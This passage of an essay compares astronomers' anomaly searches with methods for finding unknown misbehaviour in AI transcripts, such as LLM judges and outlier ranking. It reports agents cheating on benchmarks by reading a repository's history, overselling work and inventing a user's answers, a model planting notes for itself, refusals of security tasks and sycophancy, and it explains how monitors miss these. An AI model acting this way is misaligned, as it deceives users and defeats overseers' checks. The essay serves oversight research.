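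A few months later, with GPT-5.4, both staff and users noticed a much bigger increase. This time OpenAI checked where the goblin mentions occurred. ChatGPT let users pick a personality, and one of them, "Nerdy", had standing instructions to use language playfully and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had merely picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

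The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had made it worse. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the datasets checked, it tended to score the answers with creatures higher.

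That still didn't explain why people who had never chosen Nerdy were seeing goblins in their answers. OpenAI tracked the words through training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. It thinks a feedback loop helped spread them. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and the model then mentioned goblins more often. Some of its answers went into the examples used for later fine-tuning, which made the habit stronger. The reward signal's bias toward these words is well measured. The loop is more of an inference, though a search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing the two words.

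OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, and employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex. When OpenAI's chief scientist asked it to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

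As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. People outside the company found the instruction and began discussing it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) suggests that OpenAI published its explanation because of this discussion.

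### What noticing depended on

Many people saw the Voorwerp before one of them asked about it. If Galaxy Zoo had shown each galaxy to only one volunteer, that volunteer would probably not have mentioned it. Far more people use ChatGPT than ever sorted galaxies, but a conversation usually has only one human reader, so nobody else can notice something odd in it. The goblins were noticed anyway because they appeared in many conversations, but a behavior that appears only once is lost if the user ignores it.

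The people who noticed oddities also needed a way to describe something that fitted no category. Van Arkel could ask her question on the forum, and ChatGPT's users could complain that it was overfamiliar. Developers also collect simpler reactions, such as ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but a rating alone doesn't explain what was strange.

Finally, someone who could act on the report had to read it. The Voorwerp remained a puzzle until astronomers with access to large telescopes studied it, and the volunteers had been collecting peas for 11 months before Cardamone began her analysis. At OpenAI, a safety researcher could get two words added to an official check.

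With both the peas and the goblins, people turned a hunch into something a computer could count. Cardamone set color limits for the peas, and OpenAI searched for the word "goblin". The Sloan survey's data were public, so volunteers could look up spectra and write their own queries. A ChatGPT user who suspects that the model has a new habit can try more prompts, but only OpenAI can count the habit across everyone's conversations.

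An AI developer that wanted a forum like Galaxy Zoo's would need a place for users to post odd outputs, and staff who read the posts and could check the logs. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a related framework for publishing cases of misaligned behavior soon after someone observes them, even before the company has explained or fixed them. Pearl (2026), in *Be Transparent Only If Asked*, describes the first six cases, all from the previous six months. In 27 instances during training, for example, an unreleased model planted instructions for itself in the summaries it wrote to continue long tasks, much like the hypothetical agent that left notes for its successor. Outsiders can learn from these reports what to look for, but the framework is for publishing the company's own findings, not for collecting those of outsiders as the Galaxy Zoo forum did.

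### The vivid and the subtle

One objection is that people miss subtle oddities because they notice only vivid ones. *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts* (2025) makes a similar complaint about volunteer searches in astronomy. It describes them as slow, hard to scale up and subjective, because nobody can say exactly what counts as odd, and adds that volunteers may be less reliable than experts.

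The oddities that users of AI models make public tend to be vivid. Goblins are one example, and swearing, the subject of TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*, is another. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounts the letter "e" in a word and then insists on its answer. People understandably share such things, but the number of people who do is little indication of how much they matter.

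Weird & Wonderful only partly supports the objection. Volunteers agreed more about collisions than about lenses, but some still found the lenses, and experienced volunteers did so more often. The subtle objects got lost only if someone ranked the images by votes. A forum doesn't have to rank posts by votes, since one good post is enough if the right person reads it. A vivid oddity can also lead to duller ones. While investigating goblins, OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

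The objection is much stronger for private harm. Suppose a model warmly and skillfully encourages a lonely user to distrust their family. The user may be grateful and has no reason to report it, and nobody else sees the conversation. Users may not report flattery either, since many liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. Other harms are invisible even to an alert user. If a model gives slightly worse financial advice to people who write in imperfect English, each answer may look reasonable, and no user sees the answers that others received. More users and a better forum would do little to expose these behaviors, so a person or program would have to read the conversations.

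## Transcript review by language models

Another language model, called the judge, usually reads the transcripts. Auditors can have the judge count a named behavior, but they can also ask it a broader question, such as what went wrong in each of a thousand runs, and look for patterns in the answers. Broader questions can reveal behavior that nobody had in mind, though how often depends on the question and on what the judge treats as normal.

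### How a model reads a thousand transcripts

Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes how its tool Docent analyzes transcripts. The user's coding agent writes a short program that first queries a database to select transcripts, say 100 runs. Docent then asks a language model the same question about each transcript in a separate call. In Transluce's example, the question is whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist and, if so, which ones and why. Another call puts all 100 answers into one prompt and asks the model to group them by cause. The groups are then easy to count, and further calls can subdivide them.

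The tool reads transcripts separately because they are long. When Transluce released Docent, it noted that a single agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). But the model that forms the groups receives only the answers. If a transcript contains something odd that the question didn't cover, the first call will probably leave it out of the answer, and later calls can't recover it.

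Judges also sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), which collects advice from several organizations that test AI, recommends making the judge cite the relevant passage. This reduces such false claims and gives a person something to check. Docent's reports cite the runs behind each claim, but Transluce's *Docent Agent* warns that a step can cite only what the plan passes directly into it. A summary of summaries may therefore have no link to the original transcripts.

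Docent's first published results included both an artifact and a strange behavior. In the InterCode tasks, the test environment lacked software packages that the agent tried to use. When Transluce added them, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 68.6 to 78 percent. In one transcript, GPT-4o failed repeatedly and then began producing nonsense about "chestnut facts", a behavior that probably no one would have thought to write a test for.

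### Where the question comes from

A Docent user starts with a question, which can be quite open. One of Transluce's examples asks for "actionable, prevalent failure modes" and defines both adjectives, but doesn't name any failure. *Hodoscope* classed Docent as supervised, which better fits its older search function, where the user described the kind of result wanted and Docent looked for matches. Transluce's *Search and clustering* no longer recommends that as the main way to work. Even so, a person who asks about failures has already chosen what to look for, and the answer would not include an agent that completed its task and left notes for its successor.

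Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute built with Meridian Labs, requires more work from the researcher. Dubois and colleagues use it to illustrate a seven-step process. The researcher first sets the purpose, then prepares the transcripts, explores them, and turns the purpose into specific signals to look for. The fifth step is to write a scanner, Scout's name for a program or judge that searches for those signals. The researcher then validates the scanner and analyzes its results statistically.

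In the team's own example, people first noticed refusals by reading transcripts, then used a language model to find the rest. They had run agents on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found that agents were declining to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". A scanner that searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught a few cases but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The team then wrote instructions for a language model judge to sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials, the judge sometimes carried on with the security challenge instead of grading the transcript.

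The Insights Generator, from the company Scale AI, leaves more of the work of finding patterns to models. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of agent. An Orchestrator receives the person's question and sends out Scouts (unrelated to Inspect Scout), each of which typically looks at 50 to 200 transcripts and proposes hypotheses. The Orchestrator picks the promising ones and gives each to an Investigator, which tests it on all or much of the collection. A cheaper model extracts the relevant feature from each transcript. The Investigator then counts how often the feature occurs, compares groups such as successful and failed runs, and marks the hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. Only confirmed hypotheses go into the report, which should keep out patterns that a Scout saw by chance in a few transcripts.

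One finding came from 250 attempts at very difficult exam questions. The agent had used Python code for 112 of its wrong answers. In 94 of these, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model, so a search for error messages would have missed them. In 19 transcripts the agent cross-checked its work but never caught the mistake, because it checked calculations within the same wrong model.

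In these experiments, the person asked broadly for "notable behavioural patterns" but also listed examples, such as recurring errors, silent failures and unexpected strengths. A run on a collection of 250 to 300 transcripts cost about $44 and took 48 minutes on average.

Manglik and colleagues mainly tested whether the reports were useful. Six engineers who received one improved the software around a spreadsheet agent until it passed 57.4 percent of new tasks, up from 27 percent. Six others, working from a simpler system's report, reached 43.2 percent. On a harder set of professional tasks, both groups ended within about a point of where they started. When 12 experts rated individual findings without knowing which system produced them, the averages were 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. The reports seem to help engineers on some tasks, but none of these results measures whether the findings were new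 to anyone.

### Steps that never happened

When an agent skips a step, its transcript contains no text from that step to search for. The Insights Generator's instructions suggest that its Scouts search for text the step would have produced, then compare the transcripts that contain it with those that don't. For example, to find agents that never tested their code, a Scout could search for the output that a test program normally prints. Agents whose transcripts lack this output may have skipped testing, and if they also fail more often, the omission probably matters.

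A judge can do something similar within a single transcript. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for "overselling", or telling the user that work is more complete or better checked than it is. The judge first lists the agent's claims and then looks for evidence of each one. If the agent says that all tests pass but the transcript contains no command that runs tests, that alone counts against the agent. This method also catches the agent in the earlier example, which reports success when its log shows three failures, even if the report sounds ordinary.

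In one of the worst cases, an agent was supposed to interview its user about a product. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each one and saved them as the user's decisions. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of the sessions in a public dataset. But the team had chosen what to study by reading sessions themselves, so the judge was measuring a behavior that people had already identified.

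An agent can also skip required steps and still get a good score. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 transcripts in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect score for the outcome, and found that the agent had broken at least one procedural rule in 48 of them. In some, it was required to use a calculator tool but did the arithmetic without it. Other violations were probably trivial, such as writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message.

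All of these searches depend on knowing which step should have been taken. Written procedures specify the step for some tasks, and a language model can often guess it for others. If no person or model thinks of a step, the searches won't check whether it is missing.

### Conversations that upset the user

Users often react to a model's mistakes even when they don't report them. They repeat themselves, become curt or get discouraged. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these reactions to search ChatGPT conversations.

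Model judges first look for past conversations in which the user's mood worsens, using only data from people whose settings allow it. For each one, a judge checks whether ChatGPT did anything misaligned that might have caused the change. If so, the judge explains what went wrong and quotes the evidence. Models then group these diagnoses into common themes. The judge can find faults without being told which ones to expect and without users reporting them on a forum.

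Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. That makes them a better place to look than a random sample, but violations may still be rare among them. Sheahan reports the ratio without the underlying rates. If 2 percent of other conversations broke the rules, for instance, only about 4 percent of these would. The comparison also counts only violations of existing rules, so it gives little information about faults that the rules don't cover.

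The examples show more clearly what the method can add. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but didn't make clear whether that meant some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows without asking or suggesting a backup. A judge that saw only the code might reasonably have passed it, but the user then wrote that all the data had gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to do the next step instead of doing it, though any one of those replies would have been fine by itself.

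A third case was found partly by luck. A user asked ChatGPT to polish messages begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT cautioned against asking for money, then wrote the message. The judge had flagged the conversation because it wrongly attributed the distress in the draft messages to the user.

Sheahan's team checked whether the method would recover known differences between models, and it did. For example, the judges found GPT-5's tone less colloquial than GPT-4o's, which matched complaints on social media that GPT-5 was less warm.

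The method still depends on the user's mood getting worse, and users who enjoy flattery or are grateful for harmful advice may only sound happier. Some of the problems the judges found seemed imperceptible to the users, according to Sheahan, but something in the conversation had to draw the judge's attention first.

### A look through the repository's history

The clearest evidence against relying on judges comes from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark that asks an agent to fix real bugs from public software projects. Each project's repository keeps a record of every change. In some copies of the benchmark, that record continued past the date of the bug and included the official fix. An agent could list the changes with a standard command, `git log`, and copy the answer.

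The *Hodoscope* team showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether anything was suspicious or problematic. The model called it "a routine investigation step". When the team described the known shortcut and asked again, the model identified the problem at once.

The experiment covers one action and one judge, and the judge's first answer was understandable. Programmers often look through a project's history. Doing so was cheating here only because this history contained the answer, which the judge couldn't tell from the command. A human reviewer who didn't know that might have passed the action too. The second prompt supplied this fact along with the warning, so the experiment can't show whether the judge first failed to consider that the action could be cheating or just lacked the information to recognize it.

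The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used language models as judges to look for cheating in its own tests of AI agents. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the judges became significantly more reliable when they were given the intended solutions. But someone has to know which information to supply. Other users of the benchmark had already reported agents reading future changes in a repository's history, so CAISI searched its logs for that behavior.

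The experiment also illustrates a more general worry that judges share the expectations of the people who design tests. The designers left the history in place, presumably because they didn't think of it as a way to cheat. A language model learns what programmers consider normal from text that programmers wrote, so it is likely to overlook the same things. Suppose the designers and a judge each miss 10 percent of problems. Only 1 percent will get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 10 percent will if they miss the same problems.

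Shared expectations don't explain all of a judge's mistakes, however. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave a judge complete transcripts and the source code of a program that checked agents' actions against fixed rules. Although the judge had the rules in that code, it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program caught, and it sometimes made excuses for the agent. Adding the server's logs didn't help.

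One partial remedy is to describe what should happen and have the judge flag everything else. CAISI began with deliberately "overzealous" judges, asking some of them to flag any successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then reviewed the results and refined the instructions. The finished system found that GPT-4o had disabled a server by flooding it with random data instead of exploiting the security flaw specified in the task. This approach can miss an agent that copies the official fix from the repository's history, because its solution matches the expected one, so the judge also has to check how the agent got there.

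### Judges and astronomers' classifiers

Astronomers have a similar problem with classifiers, the programs that sort objects into known classes. Suppose a classifier knows only supernovae, variable stars and active galaxies. It gives each new object a raw score *z* for each class, and a common way to turn the scores into probabilities is

p(class) = exp(z of that class) / sum of exp(z) over all classes.

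Scores of 2, 0 and −1 become about 84, 11 and 4 percent. An object unlike anything the classifier knows might match every class poorly and score −3, −5 and −6. But only the differences between the scores affect the result, so the classifier again reports an 84 percent chance of a supernova. The probabilities of the three classes have to add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these". The Sloan survey's software made a comparable mistake when it classified most of the Green Peas as stars.

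A judge with a fixed list of categories can fail in the same way. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that reviewed an AI agent handling customers' transactions. People had confirmed 30 defect patterns, and 15 of them, including problems with safety and error recovery, fit none of the judge's three scoring categories. The paper distinguishes defects that a judge fails to detect from those it detects but has no category for. Adding a category could fix the second problem but not necessarily the first.

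Unlike the classifier, a judge can also describe something that fits no category. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes instructions that list known ways to cheat on each benchmark and add an "other" category. Three models review each transcript, each giving a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. The "other" category lets a judge report cheating that nobody has listed, provided that the judge recognizes it as cheating. Opus 4.6, for example, could describe the `git log` command in its own words, but called it routine.

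### Do better judges solve the problem?

One reply is that judges are improving quickly, and there is good evidence for this. Sheahan's team built a test set from real conversations and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. GPT-5 found more real problems than the older OpenAI models o3 and o1, with fewer false alarms for its level of detection, and its severity ratings were closer to those of human experts. Letting a judge think longer also helped, but less. Sheahan concludes that o1, then only about a year old, had not been capable enough for this work.

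*Hodoscope* also reports results that support this reply. Its team used coding tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, and told the judges to look for cheating but gave them no examples. They measured how often a judge rated a random cheating transcript as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-4o-mini scored 62 percent, and GPT-5.4-mini, a much newer model, scored 97.

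The team then added six examples of cheating to the instructions. *Hodoscope* reports that this raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 68 percent but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's to 93. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5 percent of honest transcripts, GPT-5.4-mini caught 58 percent of the cheating, down from 86 percent. The examples may have focused it on particular tricks at the expense of others. The team tried only one set of examples, chosen in under ten minutes, so the size of the drop may not be reliable. Still, a strong judge may catch more cheating when its instructions are less specific.

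These tests are limited because people had already decided what counted as a problem. The judges in the cheating experiment were told to look for cheating and that modifying the tests was never acceptable. Sheahan's severity scores measure how well a judge agrees with experts, so a judge that detected a danger the experts had missed would look worse calibrated. The search may also be getting harder, since *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) reports that surprising behaviors have become harder to find as models have improved.

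A better judge than Opus 4.6 might well flag the possibility that a repository's history contains the fix. Checking this would require opening the repository and comparing the dates, which a judge given only the transcript can't do.

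## Ranking by unusualness

A program that ranks items by unusualness only has to measure how much each item differs from the rest, whereas a judge has to recognize something as a problem to report it. The program needs no question, list of faults or labeled examples, so in principle it could find a kind of item that nobody has described.

Astronomers usually start by turning each object into features, a fixed list of numbers such as its brightness through several color filters. A program then compares these lists and gives every object an outlier score. Finally, people inspect as many of the highest-scoring objects as they have time for. The choice of features influences what they find at least as much as the scoring does, although most of the mathematics is in the scoring.

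### Isolation forests

Liu, Ting and Zhou invented the isolation forest, one of the most common scoring methods, in 2008. Their paper *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* describes anomalies as "few and different". If a program keeps splitting a dataset in two at random places, such items soon end up alone.

*RIFT* (2026), which proposes a newer detector, sets out the standard procedure:

1. Draw a small random sample of the items, for example 256 of them.
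2. Pick one feature at random, and a random cutting point between its lowest and highest values in the sample.
3. Separate the items below the cut from those above it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each part until every item is alone or the number of cuts reaches a limit.

The result is one tree, and an item's path length is the number of cuts it took to isolate that item. Suppose the only feature is brightness, 255 galaxies have values between 0 and 1, and one has a value of 10. The first cut falls somewhere between 0 and 10, so nine times out of ten it separates the bright galaxy from all the others. An ordinary galaxy takes far more cuts to isolate because many others have similar brightness. *Combining outlier analysis algorithms to identify new physics at the LHC* (2020) gives an example from particle physics in which an odd point took four cuts to isolate and an ordinary one took thirteen.

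A single tree depends heavily on luck, so the program grows many trees from different samples, often 100, and averages the path lengths. It then converts the average into a score:

s = 2^(−E[h] / c(n))

Here E[h] is the item's average path length, n is the size of each sample, and c(n) is the average path length in a random tree of that size. *Why Are You Weird?* (2021) gives the formula

c(n) = 2H(n) − 2, where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

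With 256 items, H is about 6.12 and c about 10.2. An item with an average path of 4 scores about 0.76, and one with an average path of 12 scores about 0.44. An item whose average path equals c scores 0.5. *Anomaly Detection in Beehives* (2021) treats scores close to 1 as anomalous and scores around 0.5 or lower as normal. If a tree reaches its limit with several items still together, the program adds the expected number of further cuts for a group of that size.

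The small samples make the method fast and help when odd items resemble one another. In the earlier example, an agent left notes for its successor in 40 of 10,000 transcripts. If the features captured the notes, those 40 transcripts would lie close together and make one another harder to isolate. But a random sample of 256 contains only about one of the 40, so it has no similar neighbor in that tree. If the agent left notes in 2,000 transcripts, each sample would contain about 51 of them, and none would look unusual.

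The isolation forest has more trouble with an item that is odd in only one respect. With 21 features, each cut has a 1 in 21 chance of using the one that matters, so only about 39 percent of trees will use it within ten cuts. With 1,000 features, only about 1 percent will. The method can still do well with many features if they overlap, because an oddity then affects several of them at once.

### Distances between spectra

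Other methods measure how far apart items are. *The weirdest SDSS galaxies* (Baron and Poznanski, 2016) does this with 2,355,926 galaxy spectra from the Sloan survey, using the brightness at each of 15,700 wavelengths as features. It uses a random forest, a large set of decision trees that normally learns to sort items into known classes. Baron and Poznanski created two classes for the forest to learn because they had none.

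They built artificial spectra by drawing the brightness at each wavelength at random from the real spectra. Each value was realistic by itself, but the values no longer fitted together. They then trained the forest to tell real spectra from artificial ones, which it could do only by learning how the parts of a real spectrum are related.

Each tree leads a spectrum through a series of yes-or-no questions to an end point, called a leaf. Spectra that often reach the same leaf are similar, so Baron and Poznanski defined the distance between two of them as

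distance = 1 − (trees that put both in the same "real" leaf) / (trees that classify both as real).

A galaxy's "weirdness score" is its average distance from the others. The two researchers examined the 400 galaxies with the highest scores, or about one in every 5,900. They found gravitational lenses, close pairs of galaxies, galaxies containing supernovae, galaxies with oddly moving gas, and several other kinds. Earlier searches, each designed for one kind of object, had reported only a fraction of them.

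The ranking depended on which spectra the program compared. About 700,000 of them were similarly noisy, with only their strongest features visible. A forest trained on the whole collection relied mainly on those features and made little use of the weaker ones that show up in clearer spectra. Baron and Poznanski therefore divided the spectra into eight groups by noise level and trained the forest separately on each, which produced better outliers.

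### What the features leave out

A very unusual object can still get an ordinary score if its oddity doesn't affect the features. In *Astronomaly*, Lochner and Bassett (2020) ran an isolation forest on 61,578 Galaxy Zoo images. They drew contours around each galaxy at several brightness levels, fitted an ellipse to each contour and used 21 numbers describing the ellipses as features. Ellipses fit most galaxies well but not colliding pairs, so the ranking was good at finding collisions. The first tenth of the list contained 60 percent of those in an existing catalog.

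The same ranking could not have found the Green Peas, which are unusual only in color, because none of the 21 numbers describes color. A ranking based only on color would miss a galaxy that is unusual only in shape. Lochner and Bassett suggest combining several sets of features and several scoring methods, but warn that no combination is guaranteed to find every conceivable anomaly.

Even good features can miss an unusual object if the measurements are too sparse. In *A Granular Method for Finding Anomalous Light Curves and their Analogs*, Tirumala, Martínez-Galarza and colleagues used a version of the random forest method to score 147,036 light curves from the Kepler space telescope for unusualness. When they kept only a tenth of the measurements, to imitate a ground-based survey, known rare objects still scored highly. But one star that the program had flagged in the full data no longer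 stood out, because its pattern of fluctuations was hard to see in the sparser record.

A neural network can learn which properties of a light curve matter. One approach is to train it to predict the next point in the curve and flag any object that departs from the prediction. *Real-Time Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Transient Surveys* (2021) compared such a network with a simpler model that had a limited set of adjustable parameters. The network was worse at detecting anomalies. Lochner explains that it was flexible enough to fit essentially any source, including the strange ones, so their prediction errors were too small to reveal them. The simpler model could describe only ordinary events, so its large errors helped identify unusual ones.

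Researchers can also train a network to classify galaxies and then use its internal numbers as features. These learned features are often better for grouping similar galaxies, but they can make outlier ranking worse. Lochner compares two maps of the same Galaxy Zoo images. On the map made from hand-designed shape features, the galaxies that volunteers had called odd are scattered mostly around the edges, where an outlier score would detect them. On the map made from learned features, they form much tighter groups deep among the ordinary galaxies, where an outlier score would miss them. Lochner says this happens frequently.

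One explanation, from *Learning to Detect Interesting Anomalies* (Vafaei Sadr, Bassett and Sekyi, 2022), is that a network learns features that suit the common classes, so a rare object stands out in them only by chance. The researchers trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and then gave it some twos. At first the twos lay among the zeros and ones in the network's features, although a person would have noticed them immediately, because the training had not required the network to represent what makes a two different.

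Tight groups are still useful, because anyone who finds one odd galaxy can look at its neighbors. But the outlier score may not help find the first one.

### Anomalous and interesting

Even if the features are good and the top-ranked objects really are the most unusual ones, they may still be useless. Lochner distinguishes anomalous objects, which differ from the rest of the data, from interesting ones, which a scientist would want to study. A program can use the data to calculate how anomalous an object is, but whether the object is interesting depends on who is looking. Lochner and Bassett point out that most astronomers want to skip artifacts, while the person responsible for data quality wants to see them, and that a specialist in variable stars may not care about a strange supernova.

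Artifacts usually appear at the top of such rankings, as they did in Weird & Wonderful, but their share varies widely. Lochner and Bassett describe only a few among their high scorers, and only 2.5 percent of Baron and Poznanski's outliers came from instrument problems. Baron and Poznanski had first removed measurements that the survey had marked as bad, along with a band of wavelengths contaminated by light from the night sky.

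Cleaning the data this way can erase real signals. Tirumala and colleagues replaced any brightness value more than three standard deviations from the rest of its light curve with an average of nearby values. This removes spikes caused by cosmic rays hitting the detector, but it would also remove a real flash that lasted half an hour, the interval between Kepler's measurements. If Bell's group had smoothed its charts in a similar way, it might have erased the quarter inch of scruff.

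Familiar objects can also rank above strange ones. Boyajian's star is famous for irregular dips in brightness that astronomers struggled to explain. Tirumala and colleagues' method placed it in the top 7 percent of 147,036 light curves, or roughly the top 10,000. The typical score of one well-known class of pulsating star was in the top 0.6 percent. People reading the list from the top might have stopped long before reaching Boyajian's star.

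Lochner and Bassett produced the same problem on purpose. They simulated about 50,000 curves, 99 percent of them from two ordinary classes and the rest from three rare ones. They labeled one rare class boring, like an artifact, and another very interesting. A standard outlier method gave particularly high scores to the boring class and low ones to the interesting class, whose curves looked more like the ordinary ones. They chose the labels arbitrarily, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. But the boring curves really were more unusual, so a better outlier algorithm wouldn't necessarily help. Astronomaly therefore has a person rate some of the top objects and adjusts the ranking to match.

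AI auditors should expect the same mixture. The most unusual transcripts in a collection may well be ones where a tool crashed, the output was cut off or the task was in a language no other task used. Some of these will matter to somebody, like the missing software packages that Transluce found with Docent.

### Glitch tokens

An early discovery about language models came from looking at their embeddings, the learned lists of numbers that a model stores for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 had about 50,000 tokens. In early 2023, the researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were grouping the tokens of related models by their embeddings when they noticed peculiar strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", close to the center of the whole collection.

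Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 models to repeat these strings, which they called glitch tokens. Language models can normally repeat a string easily, but these models often evaded the request, insulted the user or produced a different word, such as "distribute" in place of "SolidGoldMagikarp".

The likely explanation is that the vocabulary came from different text than the models were trained on. A separate program had chosen the vocabulary by finding strings that were frequent in one collection, and some of these were the names of very active Reddit users. The training text seems to have contained these names rarely or not at all, so the models learned almost nothing about them, and the names' embeddings probably stayed close to their initial values.

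This was an unknown unknown, since nobody had a test that asked models to repeat obscure usernames. An ordinary outlier ranking would probably have missed it, because the strings lay near the center, and an isolation forest takes longest to isolate items in the middle of the range. Lochner's odd galaxies were similarly hidden inside the cloud of data points. Rumbelow and Watkins found the strings because they read the list of tokens near the center, thought some looked strange and tried them out. Poorly trained tokens are now a known unknown, and researchers have written programs that search a model's vocabulary for them.

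The embeddings described single tokens and did not record model behavior. They helped people choose what to try, but the strange behavior appeared only when someone wrote a prompt. Ranking transcripts is different because the behavior has already happened, and the difficulty is representing it in numbers.

### Features for a transcript

The simplest features are counts, such as the number of steps, the length of the text, the time taken and the number of tools used. They take little compute and would reveal an agent that repeats the same command 200 times. They would probably not reveal the agent that left notes for its successor, because adding a few lines to a file barely changes any of the counts.

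A more detailed description would record the order of the actions, such as reading a file, editing it and then running the tests. This could reveal an agent that edits the tests before running them, though the notes would still look like an ordinary edit.

Text embeddings take the wording into account. A language model converts each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. But most of a transcript's meaning is about the task. A 50-word note makes up 1 percent of a 5,000-word transcript and would barely change its embedding, whereas the embedding of a beekeeping task would differ a lot from those of thousands of programming tasks. Embedding each action separately would give the note more weight but would create many more items to rank.

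Auditors with access to a model's internals can also use its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. These may contain information that is missing from the text itself. But auditors who can only send prompts to a company's model cannot see its activations. Activations also have the same weakness as other learned features, because training shaped them for predicting text and completing tasks.

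None of these features would clearly mark the agent that writes "all tests pass" after three failures, because none of them records whether the claim agrees with the log.

### Tests on agent logs

The most careful comparison of these features is *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), which studies agents that fail without any error message. It uses 660 runs in which an agent served a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. A run succeeded if the database ended in the correct state.

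They recorded the model's activations just before each action. For every step, they calculated how many standard deviations each activation lay from its average in successful runs, and combined the results into one number:

z = √(average of ((activation − mean) / standard deviation)²)

A run's score was the highest z among its steps, on the assumption that one unusual step makes the whole run unusual. Text embeddings and simple counts provided alternative scores. Each kind of score was judged by how often a random failed run scored higher than a random successful one, which would happen 50 percent of the time by guessing.

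| What the score used | Failed run scored higher |
|---|---|
| Activations | 78.7% |
| Number of steps | 71.6% |
| Length of transcript | 64.0% |
| Text embedding | 55.1% |

Activations did best, but part of their advantage came from length, since failed runs tended to be longer. Correcting for length lowered their result to 67.9 percent. A test on failures in which no tool had reported an error gave 62.4 percent, with an uncertainty range of roughly 52 to 72.

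The text embedding's poor result is partly an artifact of which model played the customer. The embedding reached 80.5 percent in earlier runs, when GPT-4o played the customer, but 54.7 percent when a smaller open model did. The activations' result rose slightly with the same change. The embedding had evidently depended on how the simulated customer wrote, so an auditor who ranked transcripts by their text could also end up studying the simulated users.

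The method also needed a set of runs already known to be successful, so it was not a pure outlier ranking. Only 64 of the 660 runs had succeeded, so if the program had looked for the most unusual runs in the whole collection, it might well have put the successes at the top.

The same reservation applies to Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025). *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* described each run of a group of cooperating agents with 16 features, mostly counts and times, and fitted an isolation forest to normal runs. On a research and writing assistant, the forest labeled 88.9 percent of the test runs correctly, but 64 percent of all the runs were anomalous, so labeling every run anomalous would have been correct about 64 percent of the time. The task was also fairly easy, because a run counted as anomalous if, among other things, any agent or tool ran more than once,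 and repetition directly increases the number of steps. Two stronger methods mostly missed short runs that had strayed from the expected path without repeating anything, which are closer to what an auditor would need help finding.

Results are much worse when the mistakes look ordinary. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detection methods on 17,180 actions by agents solving puzzles arranged like escape rooms. Every action had a known correct answer, and about a fifth of the actions were wrong. Among the methods that used no labels, only language models asked to spot the errors did better than chance, scoring 54 to 60 percent on the same scale as in the table. The best method trained on labeled errors scored 88 percent. A wrong number in a calculation looks much like a right one, so most errors may not have been outliers in the features used, which would explain the low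 scores without labels.

These experiments measure how well a ranking finds failures, which is reasonable because failures can be checked. But a failed task is something researchers already know to look for, so we can't tell from the results how well any of the methods would find a new kind of behavior, especially in runs that succeed.

### What nobody seems to have tried

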